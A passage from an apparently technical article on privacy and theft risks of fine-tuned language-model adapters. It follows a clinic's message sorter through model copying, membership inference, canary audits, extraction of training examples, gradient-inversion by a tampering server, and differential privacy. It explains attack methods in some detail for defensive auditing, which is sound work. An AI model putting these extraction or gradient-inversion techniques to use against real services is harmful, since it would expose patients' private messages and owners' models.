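The clinic might instead charge by the message. At one cent each, 10,000 messages would cost the practice 100 dollars. If the practice had its own nurses sort them at 20 seconds per message, the work would take almost 56 hours. The clinic would have to charge far more than a cent per message to make copying cost more than the nurses' time, and at that price honest customers might prefer to sort their own messages too.

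A limit on query volume has the same problem. A practice that receives 40 messages a day sends 10,000 queries in 250 working days of normal use, so it can build a training set without sending any query that looks unusual.

### What the answers reveal about an adapter's structure

A copier who knows the public base model can also compare it with the service. In *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied what a copier can learn from this comparison about the kind of adaptation and its rank. (PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, covers LoRA, soft prompts and similar methods.) They queried only services they had built themselves, not commercial ones.

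The tester sends the same input to the service and to a local copy of the base model, then subtracts the base model's scores from the service's to isolate the effect of the adaptation on that input. The tester repeats this for many inputs and measures how large the differences are, how often the top answer changes, how much the model's certainty shifts, and how many independent directions the differences have. A simple classifier, trained on other services whose structure the tester knows, then predicts the structure of the new one from these measurements.

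With full scores, the classifier often identified the kind of adaptation. It was right in 8 of 12 cases on the language model BERT, 21 of 24 on RoBERTa and 12 of 18 on DeBERTa. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The task for all three models was to determine whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier was less reliable at identifying rank, even though it only had to choose between low (up to 16), middle (up to 128) and high. It got 8 of 9 right on BERT but 4 of 9 on DeBERTa, which is close to chance.

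In a separate comparison of interfaces, the share of correct guesses depended on what the service returned:

| What the service returns | Kind of adaptation | Range of the rank |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 0.417 | 0.778 |
| Highest scores only | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Label only | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| (Random guessing) | 0.250 | 0.333 |

This method therefore still worked when some scores were withheld, but not when all of them were. Yao and colleagues point out that their method only observes and does not search for inputs near the boundary between two classes, where labels alone can carry more information.

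The classifier did worse on models that write free text, identifying the kind of adaptation in 6 of 12 cases, too few to distinguish from chance. Once the service and the base model have chosen different words, they are continuing different texts, so their later scores differ for that reason as well as because of the adaptation. When Yao and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B answer with a single label and read the scores for that one token, the classifier identified the kind correctly in all 36 cases and the rank in all 27.

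Yao and colleagues treat this as a check on the mechanism rather than an attack on typical chat services. The clinic's case is uncomfortably similar, though, because its sorter is a model of the same size that answers with a class name. If the sorter returned scores, an outsider could probably work out its structure. That alone would do no harm, since the clinic is happy to tell anyone the sorter's rank.

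An outsider also has to be careful about trusting such a guess, because the classifier can name only structures from its training set. Yao and colleagues added a test meant to reject unfamiliar structures, but it accepted all 15 cases of DoRA, a close variant of LoRA, as ordinary LoRA adapters.

Knowing the structure did not make the adapter much easier to copy. In one experiment on BERT with the full query budget, a copy built with the inferred structure reached 0.811 agreement, against 0.791 for a copy trained by plain distillation. However, the tester first had to use queries to infer the structure. The structure-guided method needed 200 queries to reach 0.80 agreement, while plain distillation needed 100.

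A second experiment gave all methods the same number of queries and also counted the cost of training:

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement | Size | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original adapter | 0.722 | 1.000 | 10.2 MB | not counted |
| Adapter with the inferred structure | 0.356 | 0.377 | 10.2 MB | 1.00 |
| Adapter with the true structure | 0.332 | 0.358 | 10.2 MB | 1.00 |
| Plain distilled model | 0.333 | 0.339 | 268.5 MB | 0.60 |
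| Distilled model converted to an adapter | 0.517 | 0.563 | 10.2 MB | 4.46 |

Guessing would score about 0.333, since the task has three classes. Only the copier who first distilled a separate model and then converted it into an adapter scored well above that, and this took more than four times as much training. Being told the true structure did not help. It is unclear why agreement was so much lower here than in the first experiment. Still, the two experiments together give an owner little reason to rely on keeping the rank or the layers secret to protect the adapter.

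The comparison with the base model was more successful at recognising a particular adapter. Yao and colleagues trained several LoRA adapters on the same task, with the same base, layers and rank, so that only the training run differed. They then tried to tell whether two sets of answers came from the same adapter. On five services held out of training, the area under the ROC curve was 0.940 (chance is 0.5). A threshold that accepted 95 per cent of true matches also accepted 10 per cent of non-matching pairs.

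An owner could use such a test to look for a stolen adapter file behind someone else's service. Suppose the owner screens 1,000 unrelated services and one that runs the stolen file. The test will probably flag the service running the stolen file, but with a false positive rate of 0.10 it will also flag about 1,000 × 0.10 = 100 unrelated ones. Any one flagged service then has about a 1 in 100 chance of running the stolen file, which is enough to justify investigating it further but far too little to support an accusation.

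The false-match rate is uncertain with only five services. It might be lower for services that do quite different jobs, because Yao and colleagues made the non-matching pairs as similar as they could. The test also needs full scores from every service it screens. It is designed to detect the same file, but a functional copy comes from a separate training run, which the test is trained to classify as a non-match.

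### Copying models that write text

Free-text answers give a copier more to imitate than class names do, but each query also has many more possible correct answers. The standard method trains the copy to give a high probability to each word of the service's answer. Liang, Ye and colleagues argue in *“Yes, My LoRD.” Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (2025) that with few queries this method makes the copy memorise particular wordings.

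In their method, LoRD, the copy writes two answers of its own to each query. After a training step guided by the service's answer, LoRD checks which of the two became more probable and treats it as the better one, y⁺, and the other as the worse one, y⁻. If neither seems good enough, the service's answer, yₛ, takes the place of y⁺. Training then reduces

log[P(y⁻)/P(y⁺)] + clip(log[P(y⁻)/P(yₛ)]),

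where P is the probability that the copy gives to an answer. The first term favours the copy's better answer over its worse one. The second keeps the copy close to the service, and "clip" limits how far this term can pull. (The full method also passes the sum through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1.)

Liang and colleagues used LoRD to copy GPT-3.5-turbo into Llama 3 8B with fewer than 100 queries per task:

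| Task and measure | Queries | Service | Llama 3 8B before | After standard copying | After LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English, BLEU-4 | 16 | 0.313 | 0.105 | 0.245 | 0.249 |
| Everyday physical reasoning, accuracy | 64 | 0.828 | 0.622 | 0.760 | 0.785 |
| TruthfulQA, accuracy | 64 | 0.414 | 0.391 | 0.381 | 0.408 |

BLEU-4, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference, rose from 0.105 to about 0.25. Sixteen sentences can't teach a model Czech, so Llama 3 8B must already have had most of the ability it needed, and a good part of the gain probably came from learning the expected form of the answer. Sixteen sentences from a human translator might have raised the score as much, but the comparison does not include them.

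Liang and colleagues report two ratios that help with this problem. Fidelity is the copy's score divided by the service's, and performance-up is the copy's score divided by the same model's score before copying. For LoRD on physical reasoning, fidelity is 0.785/0.828 = 0.95 and performance-up is 0.785/0.622 = 1.26. Fidelity alone would not show that the copier's model already scored about three-quarters as high as the service before copying.

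A larger, newer comparison gives less reason to think that clever training matters. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, used six methods to copy Llama 3.3 70B into Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000 queries each. They measured the copies' average accuracy on six sets of test questions and used BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, to measure how similar the copies' free-text answers were to the original's.

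Standard copying reached 61.1 per cent accuracy and a similarity of 0.337, and LoRD reached 57.4 per cent and 0.289. Model Leeching, which keeps only the answer from each reply, matched standard copying on accuracy, but its replies sounded much less like the original's, with a similarity of 0.073.

More queries did not reliably help either. Liu and colleagues tried four of the methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. The accuracy of standard copying hardly changed, but its copies were much less similar to the original at 10,000 queries. Two other methods became less accurate with more queries. An owner therefore can't assume that a copier with 100 queries is harmless, or that one with ten times as many queries is ten times the threat.

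Their main comparison leaves out Llama 3.1 8B's score before copying, so it shows which method worked best but not how much any method improved the model. Both studies also copied general chat models. The 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues distinguishes attacks on a model's general abilities from attacks on one narrow function, and someone who copies an adaptation wants the narrow function. Few published experiments seem to have tried to copy a narrow function from a private adaptation of a current text-writing model when the copier had the same base model. The letter-counting experiment in *Beyond Owls* comes close, but its student model learned from answers to unrelated instructions. A real copier would ask about the task itself and could expect to learn more.

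### A test the owner can run

Published results depend heavily on the task, the base model and the copier's own data, so an owner learns more by attacking its own service and measuring how much better a copier does with the service's answers than without them. Jagielski and colleagues applied this standard in 2019 to an image model trained on a billion private Instagram pictures. They counted the attack as a success only if the copy beat a model the attacker could have trained from public labels.

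For the clinic, the test could go as follows.

1. Fix the interface exactly as customers see it, including whether it returns scores, and choose a number of queries, such as 1,000 or 10,000.
2. Collect messages that a copier could plausibly have. They must not come from the clinic's training data. Messages written by a language model will do if no others are available.
3. Send them to the sorter and train a copy on its answers, starting from the same public base.
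4. Train a control on the same messages with the same base, settings and random seed, but with labels that did not come from the sorter. The unadapted base model can supply them if it gets the five class names and a short instruction.
5. Compare how often the copy and the control agree with the sorter on a fresh set of real messages, and report the difference.

*Beyond Owls* used this kind of control when it trained a second student on answers from the unadapted base. The clinic should add a tougher control if it can, by having a nurse from outside the clinic label a few hundred of the messages, because a competing practice would surely use its own nurses this way.

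Suppose the copy agrees with the sorter on 920 of 1,000 test messages and the control on 850. The difference is 7 percentage points. To see how precise this is, the clinic counts the messages on which only one of the two models agreed with the sorter. Say that there were 90 on which only the copy did and 20 on which only the control did. The standard error of the difference is then

√(90 + 20 − (90 − 20)²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.010,

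or about 1 point, so the difference is likely to lie between 5 and 9 points. This covers only the luck of the test messages. The clinic should also repeat the training with several random seeds, because two copies trained on the same answers can differ.

A difference of 7 points means that the sorter's answers reveal something that the public base lacks. If the copy and the control both agreed with the sorter on 92 per cent of messages, a competitor could get nearly the same sorter without querying it, and the clinic would have little left to protect. If both agreed on only 60 per cent, this attack would have failed, although a better one might succeed.

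High overall agreement can hide a copy's failure on the class that matters most. If the sorter labels 3 per cent of messages urgent, a copy that never uses that label can still agree with the sorter on 97 per cent of messages. The clinic should report agreement separately for the messages its sorter labels urgent, and collect enough of them for the figure to be reliable.

The result holds only for the interface and number of queries tested. If the clinic later decides to show customers the sorter's confidence, it needs to run the test again, because someone copying the sorter will then learn more from each answer.

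## What an adaptation reveals about its training data

A copied sorter costs the clinic money, but a leaked message does a patient harm that the clinic cannot undo. Adaptation datasets are also more exposed than the huge text collections used to train base models. Each document is a tiny part of a base model's training data, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) calls reliable membership inference on large language models extraordinarily challenging, even with the strongest attacks. The clinic might train on 20,000 messages, three times each, so each message has far more influence on the resulting model.

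An outsider can also compare the sorter with the public base model, which was not trained on the clinic's messages. If one of those messages is much more probable under the sorter than under the base model, one possible explanation is that the sorter was trained on it.

### Checking whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference starts from a record the attacker already has. *Fragments to Facts* (2025) points out that the usual tests for extraction make the same assumption. In the clinic's case, a relative might have seen a message on a patient's phone. The attack would reveal to the relative that the sender was a patient of this clinic, but nothing new about the message itself.

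The attacker first needs a score for the record. With a model that writes text, this is usually the probability the model gives to the whole text. With the sorter, it can be p, the probability of the class that the nurse chose. (A user who sees only class names can approximate p by sending reworded versions and counting how often the class stays the same.)

A high p proves little by itself, because any decent sorter would assign "Can I book for Tuesday?" to appointments with a probability of 0.99. The attacker compares the sorter with reference models trained similarly but without the record. If the sorter gives 0.98 to the nurse's choice for a muddled message about a bill and a prescription, and the reference models average 0.60, the sorter may have memorised the answer. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) used a similar comparison to pick out memorised text among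 GPT-2's outputs. In its best configuration, 67 per cent of the candidates were verbatim training text.

The standard form of this test is the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and others published in 2022. It tests a single record as follows.

1. Train many adapters with the owner's method on similar data, half of them with the record and half without.
2. Compute s = ln(p/(1 − p)) for the record on each adapter. This spreads out probabilities close to 1.
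3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from adapters that had the record, and another to the scores from those that did not.
4. Compute s for the real sorter, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.

For p = 0.98, s is 3.89. When the curves centre on 4 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, the sorter's score is about 65 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not.

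*Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) calls attacks that require training several models intractable for large language models. This objection is weaker when the target is an adapter, because a determined attacker could probably train dozens of adapters.

RMIA, a later attack, works with only a few reference models. It divides the record's probability under the sorter by its average probability under the reference models, which gives 0.98/0.60 = 1.63 for the muddled message. It then computes the same ratio for many other messages and counts how many of those ratios the record's exceeds by a chosen factor. If the record's ratio exceeds 960 out of 1,000 by that factor, the record scores 0.96. Comparing the record with other messages corrects for differences that affect all messages, such as the sorter having been trained for longer than the reference models.

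These attacks threaten some patients more than others. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) warned that membership inference can identify atypical members of a training set, whose records are more likely to be sensitive. A patient who describes a rare condition is more at risk than one who asks for an appointment.

### Planting records to measure memorisation

Unlike an outsider, the clinic knows exactly what it trained on, and it can add records of its own, called canaries, for a cleaner test. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini et al., 2019) used canaries to measure how strongly a language model had memorised a secret.

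The clinic could plant the message "My booking code is 482913", with the six digits chosen at random. After training, it computes the probability that the adapted model gives to this sentence with each of the million possible codes, and ranks the codes from most to least probable. The exposure of the canary is

log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code).

If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is 19.9 bits, the maximum; if it ranks thousandth, about 10 bits. A model that has memorised nothing ranks the code at random, so exposure averages about 1.4 bits. About one canary in a thousand would reach 10 bits by luck.

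Computing exposure requires the probability the model assigns to the message text. The clinic, the host and anyone who downloads the adapter can obtain this probability, but portal users cannot, because the portal returns only classes.

### Recovering fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning data usually consists of pairs, each with an instruction and its answer. In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zongjie Li and colleagues (2025) tried to recover one half of a pair when the attacker knows all or part of the other.

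Asking the model directly was a poor way to get exact text. Researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on a popular instruction dataset and sent it 10,000 instructions, and none of its answers matched the training data exactly. But when they gave the model the true answer up to some point, it predicted the next token correctly 83 per cent of the time in a sample of 100. Full answers can fail to match despite this accuracy because a single different word early on changes everything after it. Some of the accuracy is also ordinary fluency, since a base model can predict many of the words in a sentence.

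Their method, differentiated data extraction (DDE), looks for the points where this may have happened. It records the model's answer and flags up to ten tokens that the model gave a probability below 0.8. For each flagged token, it substitutes the second most probable token and lets the model continue from there. It does the same with a base model. It then keeps two of the fine-tuned model's answers. One is the answer most like the base model's answers, which may reflect examples the fine-tuned model learned poorly. The other is the answer least like the fine-tuned model's other answers, which may reflect examples it learned very well.

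Zongjie Li and colleagues tested this on CodeLlama-7B and LLaMA2-7B, each fine-tuned on 3,000 pairs, and allowed the same number of attempts for plain querying. The table shows how often the recovered text shared at least 25 consecutive tokens with the original.

| What the attacker knows | Code, plain querying | Code, DDE | Maths, plain querying | Maths, DDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole instruction | 77.4% | 79.5% | 13.0% | 15.1% |
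| A quarter of the instruction's words | 55.3% | 58.8% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| The whole answer, but not the instruction | 16.8% | 22.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

The high code figures don't show how much of the matching text the model had memorised. An instruction that specifies a program in detail leaves few ways to write it, and the comparison has no control model that answered the same instructions without the fine-tuning. DDE added only a few points to plain querying on code. It helped more on WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, where similarity to the true answers, measured by BLEU, rose from 0.210 to 0.313. In a smaller test on maths, the attacker didn't need the right base model either. DDE scored 0.463 with Gemma-7B as the comparison and 0.465 with the true base.

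Automatic matching can also produce false alarms. The researchers tried two older attacks that need no knowledge of the data. One sends the model random web text, and the other asks it to repeat a word forever. Up to 3.2 per cent of responses counted as matches, but a manual check found that none were real. Most of the false matches were lists of multiple-choice options.

Zongjie Li and colleagues propose a defence that raises the score of the most probable token until its probability is between the attacker's threshold and 1, so that DDE finds no uncertain tokens to flag. The model's most probable answer stays the same, and on a coding test with various sampling settings, most results changed by less than 3 per cent. But the owner has to know the attacker's threshold, and the researchers concede that an attacker could estimate the true probabilities by requesting the same next token many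 times. Plain querying doesn't use the scores, so this defence would not change most of the recovery rates in the table.

All of these results are for full fine-tuning. The researchers say that DDE also applies to adapters, but they did not test it on any. The clinic's data is also unusual because the sensitive half of each pair is the message, and the other half is one of five class names. An attacker who knows only that the answer was "billing" has almost nothing to work from. The risk probably depends on how the clinic trained the adapter. If it was trained only to predict the class, training did little to make it store the wording of messages. If it was also trained to predict each word of the message, someone who downloads it could give it the start of a message and have it generate the rest. The clinic should train the adapter only to predict the class, and it can use the exposure test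 above to check whether that worked.

### Why hiding membership does not prevent extraction

Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) argue in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that a sorter that passes a membership test may still be open to extraction, and that one safe from extraction may still fail a membership test. Membership inference depends on how much training raised a text's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability is after training.

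How easily an attacker can extract a text depends on its probability under the adapted model, while the evidence that it was in the training data comes from how much adaptation raised that probability. If the base model completes a stock phrase correctly half the time and the adapted model does so 55 per cent of the time, anyone can get the adapted model to produce the phrase, but this is almost no evidence that the phrase was in the training data. If adaptation raises the probability of a patient's phone number from one in ten billion to one in ten million, that thousandfold rise is strong evidence that the number was in the training data, yet an attacker would need about ten million attempts to extract it. Differential privacy limits how much adaptation can raise a text's probability, so it cannot rule out extraction of text that was already probable.

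Liu and colleagues propose a separate measure for extraction. A service is (l, b)-inextractable for a protected set of texts if getting it to produce any run of at least l tokens from that set takes at least 2ᵇ attempts on average. If p* is the highest probability of success in one attempt, over all the protected runs, then

b = −log₂ p*.

A service with b = 0 will reproduce some protected run on the first attempt, while one with b = 20 will take about a million attempts.

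To estimate b, the tester runs the model once over each protected text and records the true next token's rank among the candidates at each step. An attacker who can adjust the sampling settings can produce a token of rank r with probability at most 1/r. If a ten-token run has eight tokens of rank 1, one of rank 2 and one of rank 4, the limit is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so b is 3. This limit overstates what a real attacker could do, because an attacker without the text doesn't know which rank to aim for at each step. The tester multiplies probabilities instead of generating text, so the method can reveal risks that a few trial queries would miss.

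Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails, a public collection of corporate correspondence, and compared the emails most exposed to extraction with those most exposed to membership inference. Repetitive emails, such as form letters, were easy to extract, and so were highly distinctive ones whose wording left few plausible continuations. The emails most exposed to membership inference were partly different, so an audit that tests only membership can miss the text that is easiest to extract. Membership scores that don't use a reference model tracked extraction more closely than scores that do, because they also measure how probable the text is under the fine-tuned model.

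They also found text outside the training data that the model would readily produce. This seems to contradict *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, which says that successfully extracting text always implies it was in the training data. That inference is reasonable for a long passage from a novel, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance, but not for a common request such as "Please could you call me back when you get a moment". A tester who finds a patient's sentence in the output should check whether a model not trained on that sentence would produce it too.

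### What an adapter reveals about its subject

An attacker may care more about the kind of data an adapter was trained on than about any single record. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) trained 36 LoRA adapters for the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, two on each of 18 public datasets. The datasets covered medicine, code, mathematics, languages other than English, and creative writing. A simple classifier was then tested on identifying each adapter's field, with no adapters from the same dataset in its training data.

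Rane gave the classifier three kinds of evidence: the adapted model's internal activations, the text it wrote, and statistics computed from the adapter's weights. The activations and text came from running the model on 200 neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine".

| Evidence | Field correct, of 36 | Accuracy | 95% interval, allowing for shared datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 15 | 42% | 19–64% |
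| Internal activations | 22 | 61% | 42–81% |
| Outputs | 23 | 64% | 42–86% |
| (Random guessing) | about 7 | 20% | |

Before training any adapter, Rane predicted that the weights would be the most informative and the outputs the least. Instead, the weights came last, and their interval includes chance. Publishing the file is still no safer than answering queries, because anyone with the file can run it on the public base and get the activations and outputs too. Rane thinks the weight statistics probably did badly because they measured the sizes of the changes to each layer and discarded their directions. The statistics also depended on rank. The classifier labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical, though only one was.

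The classifier worked just as well from the text alone, without token probabilities. But Rane prompted for free text, so the result applies to someone who downloads the clinic's adapter, not to a portal user who sees only five class names.

Recognising a specific dataset was much easier than naming the field of an unfamiliar one. When the classifier had been trained on other adapters from the same dataset, it identified the dataset at least 94 per cent of the time from any of the three kinds of evidence. This remained true when the adapters were trained on separately drawn samples, most of which overlapped little. Someone with an old export of the clinic's messages could perhaps train an adapter on it and use that to recognise the clinic's published one. Recognising a general practice's adapter reveals little, but recognising an anonymous adapter from an addiction service would be more serious.

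### What adapter updates reveal in joint training

If the clinic trains its adapter jointly with a second clinic, the updates they send can reveal the text of their messages. In a common arrangement, a central server sends each clinic a base model and an adapter. Each clinic computes gradients, which indicate how to change each number in the adapter to reduce the model's errors, and sends them to the server.

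For the LoRA layer h = W₀x + BAx, the gradient for A is

Σᵢ (Bᵀgᵢ) xᵢᵀ,

where xᵢ is the vector for token i as it enters the layer, and gᵢ is the gradient at the layer's output for that token. Each row of this matrix is therefore a weighted sum of the token vectors in the clinic's message. Normally the sum mixes many tokens together and is hard to separate.

*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) shows how a dishonest server can separate individual tokens' contributions to a gradient. (The paper swaps the letters A and B.) The server sends out a tampered base model in which most layers pass the token vectors through unchanged. The server also adds large numbers to each vector, in entries that depend on the token's position in the text, and sets B so that each row of A's gradient responds to only one position. Each row it gets back is then almost exactly a multiple of one token vector. The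 server rescales the row, subtracts the added numbers, and looks up the matching token.

The server can recover four tokens per layer from a rank-4 adapter this way, and more tokens by using more layers. In tests on 16-token texts from five datasets, Sami and colleagues recovered the text almost perfectly from three of four models and somewhat less well from BERT-large. They recovered about 98 to 100 per cent of the tokens when a clinic combined 8 texts in one update, and 42 to 52 per cent when it combined 64. Recovery also fell as texts got longer.

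A low rank therefore gives little protection against a server that can tamper with the model. It protects better against DAGER, an earlier attack that needs no tampering but works only when the update is computed from no more tokens than the adapter's rank. At rank 16, a message of a few sentences is too long for DAGER.

MineGrad makes the base model useless for any real task, but the server needs only one round of training, and Sami and colleagues note that users often download a model without verifying it. Here the clinics can easily protect themselves. If both clinics download the base model directly from its publisher and check that the file's cryptographic hash matches the published one, the server cannot substitute its own version.

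### An audit for the clinic

Before releasing the sorter, the clinic can use canaries to measure how vulnerable the model is to membership inference. It writes 2,000 unusual, invented patient messages and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. Many should have a plainly wrong label, such as a request for test results filed under billing. A model can usually reproduce a wrong label only by memorising it, so these canaries come close to the worst case. They would also make the sorter worse, so the clinic should add them only to the training data of an audit copy, trained with the same settings, and deploy a version trained without them.

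The coin tosses prevent the common mistake of planting messages that differ from the others in style or date. A test could use those differences to tell the messages apart without using the sorter. *Leak It* (2026) found that a baseline that did not use the model matched or beat every membership test the paper ran on publicly available base models. The clinic should run such a baseline too, and it should do no better than chance.

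The clinic trains perhaps 16 more adapters as reference models, using the same base and the same real messages but new coin tosses to decide which canaries to include. Each canary will then be in the training data of about half of them, as LiRA requires. The unadapted base model is a poor substitute because it never learned the clinic's sorting rules, so any message might look more probable under the sorter than under the base, whether or not it was in the training data. Liu and colleagues likewise trained their reference model on separate emails of the same kind.

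The clinic then runs the attack with exactly what each attacker would see: class names for the neighbouring practice, and everything for a downloader. Suppose that 1,000 canaries went in and 1,000 stayed out, and that two attacks give these results:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted messages it calls members | 520 of 1,000 | 41 of 1,000 |
| Left-out messages it calls members | 480 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
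| Average accuracy | 52% | 52% |

The first attack is useless because nearly half of the messages it flags as training data were not in the training set. The second correctly identifies 41 messages with almost no false positives, which would be a serious breach if the patients were real. Average accuracy cannot distinguish the two attacks, so the clinic should report the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate. For the second attack, the true positive rate is 4.1 per cent at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. With only 1,000 left-out messages, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent depends on a single message, so the clinic should also report the result at 1 per cent or use more canaries.

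Extraction needs to be reported separately, and *Leak It* recommends doing so document by document instead of as one average. For every name, phone number and distinctive phrase in the real messages, the clinic can estimate how many attempts someone who downloads the adapter would need to extract it, then repeat the estimate on an adapter trained without that message. The clinic then reports how many messages contain something that can be extracted in a realistic number of attempts, such as 10,000, but is much harder to extract from the other adapter. Extraction is easier for an attacker who would accept any patient's details. If each of 20,000 protected strings takes about a billion attempts, getting one of them could take as few as 50,000.

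*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* points out that attacks only improve, so the clinic should keep the audit copy, the reference adapters and the record of coin tosses. It can then try new attacks without retraining anything.

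## Training an adaptation with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one training record from the finished adaptation, even through attacks that nobody has invented yet. An audit tests only the attacks that its testers know about.

Imagine that the clinic could train its sorter twice, once with a particular patient's message and once without it. Training involves random choices, so either version could produce many different adapters, some more probable than others. Write M for the training procedure, and D and D′ for two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

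Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible adapters. When ε is small, any adapter the clinic might get with the message is almost as probable without it, so the adapter reveals very little about whether the message was there.

δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break this limit. Researchers often set it to 1/n, where n is the number of training records. That is loose, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. The methods below don't fail in that way, but a clinic with 20,000 messages can still require a δ of one in a million.

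### What the guarantee allows an attacker

For a membership attack, let S be the set of adapters that lead the attacker to guess that a given message was in the training data. The definition then becomes

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

It also applies to the opposite guess, with D and D′ exchanged:

1 − false positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true positive rate) + δ.

With a false positive rate of 1 per cent and δ ignored, the first limit at ε = 1 is 2.718 × 0.01, so the attacker can catch at most 2.7 per cent of the training messages. At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981 and the first limit is far above 100 per cent. The second limit is 1 − 0.99/2,981, or 99.97 per cent.

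The same reasoning across all false positive rates caps the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where chance is 0.5, at e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| ε | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.525 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.731 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.881 |
| 4 | 54.6% | 0.982 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

An ε of 8 therefore puts almost no limit on what an attacker can infer about membership. Yet *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) calls it standard practice. The usual defence is that the limit has to hold against an extreme attacker, who knows every other record and sees the model after each step of training, while real attackers know much less and do much worse. That may well be true, but then a claim about membership at ε = 8 rests more on measured attacks than on the mathematics, and a better attack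 could overturn it.

The guarantee is more useful against extraction than against membership inference. Suppose a message contains a random six-digit code, which an attacker without the adapter has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing. At ε = 8, the adapter can raise this chance to at most 2,981 in a million, or about 0.3 per cent, plus δ. Recovery of the code therefore remains unlikely, even though the same ε permits near-perfect membership inference.

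This protection limits each record's influence on the adapter, no matter who obtains the adapter or what they do with it. It does not hide what the records have in common. However small ε is, a competitor can query the sorter and copy the nurses' general way of sorting messages, which is what makes the sorter useful. A phone number that appears in 300 messages also has less protection than one that appears once. Differential privacy does not protect the new messages that users send to the finished sorter.

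### Adding noise to training

The most common way to train an adaptation with differential privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training computes one gradient for a whole batch of records. DP-SGD changes each training step as follows.

1. Draw a random batch of records and compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each one.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by C/‖gᵢ‖ if it is longer than C.
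3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the adaptation.

Clipping prevents any one message from moving the adapter by more than C in a single step, and the noise masks a change of that size. Software called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss from all the steps and calculates the final ε for a chosen δ.

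The adapter can still learn because the records in a batch often push it in the same direction. *Leaky Students* (2026) trained rank-64 LoRA adapters at ε = 8. For coding, it used batches of 128 records, C = 1 and σ = 0.60. If all 128 records push in the same direction, their combined push can reach 128, against noise of about 0.6 in that direction. One record alone can push by at most 1, which is much harder to distinguish from the noise. For medical question answering, the paper used a smaller C of 0.25 and a higher learning rate.

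The method works the same way whether it trains a soft prompt, an adapter or the whole model, but separate gradients for every record take a lot of memory. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls them computationally prohibitive for models with billions of weights, and gives this as the reason to train only a LoRA adapter, which has far fewer weights.

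### Adding noise to a vote

DP-SGD needs gradients, which commercial services rarely provide. PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) needs only the model's answers, so it also works with written prompts. PromptPATE, which Duan and others proposed in 2023, applies PATE in four steps.

1. The owner divides the private records into groups that don't overlap and writes a prompt from each, with private records as worked examples. Hanke and colleagues give about 200 as the usual number of these "teacher" prompts.
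2. The model labels a set of public messages under every teacher prompt, and the owner counts the votes for each class.
3. The owner adds random noise to the counts and keeps only the winning class as the message's label.
4. The owner tries out the newly labelled public messages as worked examples and puts the best ones in a final prompt, which is the only one it deploys.

Suppose 170 teachers vote for billing and 30 for prescriptions. A patient's message is in only one teacher's prompt, so removing it changes at most one vote. With noise of several votes, nobody can reliably tell 170 from 169, and billing still wins. If users later extract the final prompt, they get public messages labelled by noisy votes.

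A related method, DP-ICL, has teachers (usually 100) vote on every query instead of producing a final prompt. Each query takes a lot of computation and uses up some of the privacy budget, so the owner can answer only a limited number.

Whoever runs the model sees the teacher prompts, which contain real records. PATE therefore protects the clinic's patients from people who use the finished prompt, but not from the company that hosts the model.

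### What attacks still find after private training

If thech​oice of ε = 8 rests on measured attacks, those measurements need to be good. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) made the broadest set of measurements discussed here so far. They suspected that a private adaptation might leak more when its data resembles the base model's training data. Testing this required models whose training data is known, so they used small open ones: five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, two GPT-Neo models and two OLMo models.

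Marek and colleagues adapted the Pythia and GPT-Neo models, which were pretrained on the Pile, a public text collection. They used books that were in the Pile; books, code and emails that came from the same sources but were not in it; and two datasets unlike it, summaries of chat conversations and German Wikipedia. They compared full fine-tuning, training only the last layer, rank-8 LoRA, and prefix tuning, which is related to the soft prompt but adds trained vectors at every layer. They chose training settings that gave the four methods similar losses on new text.

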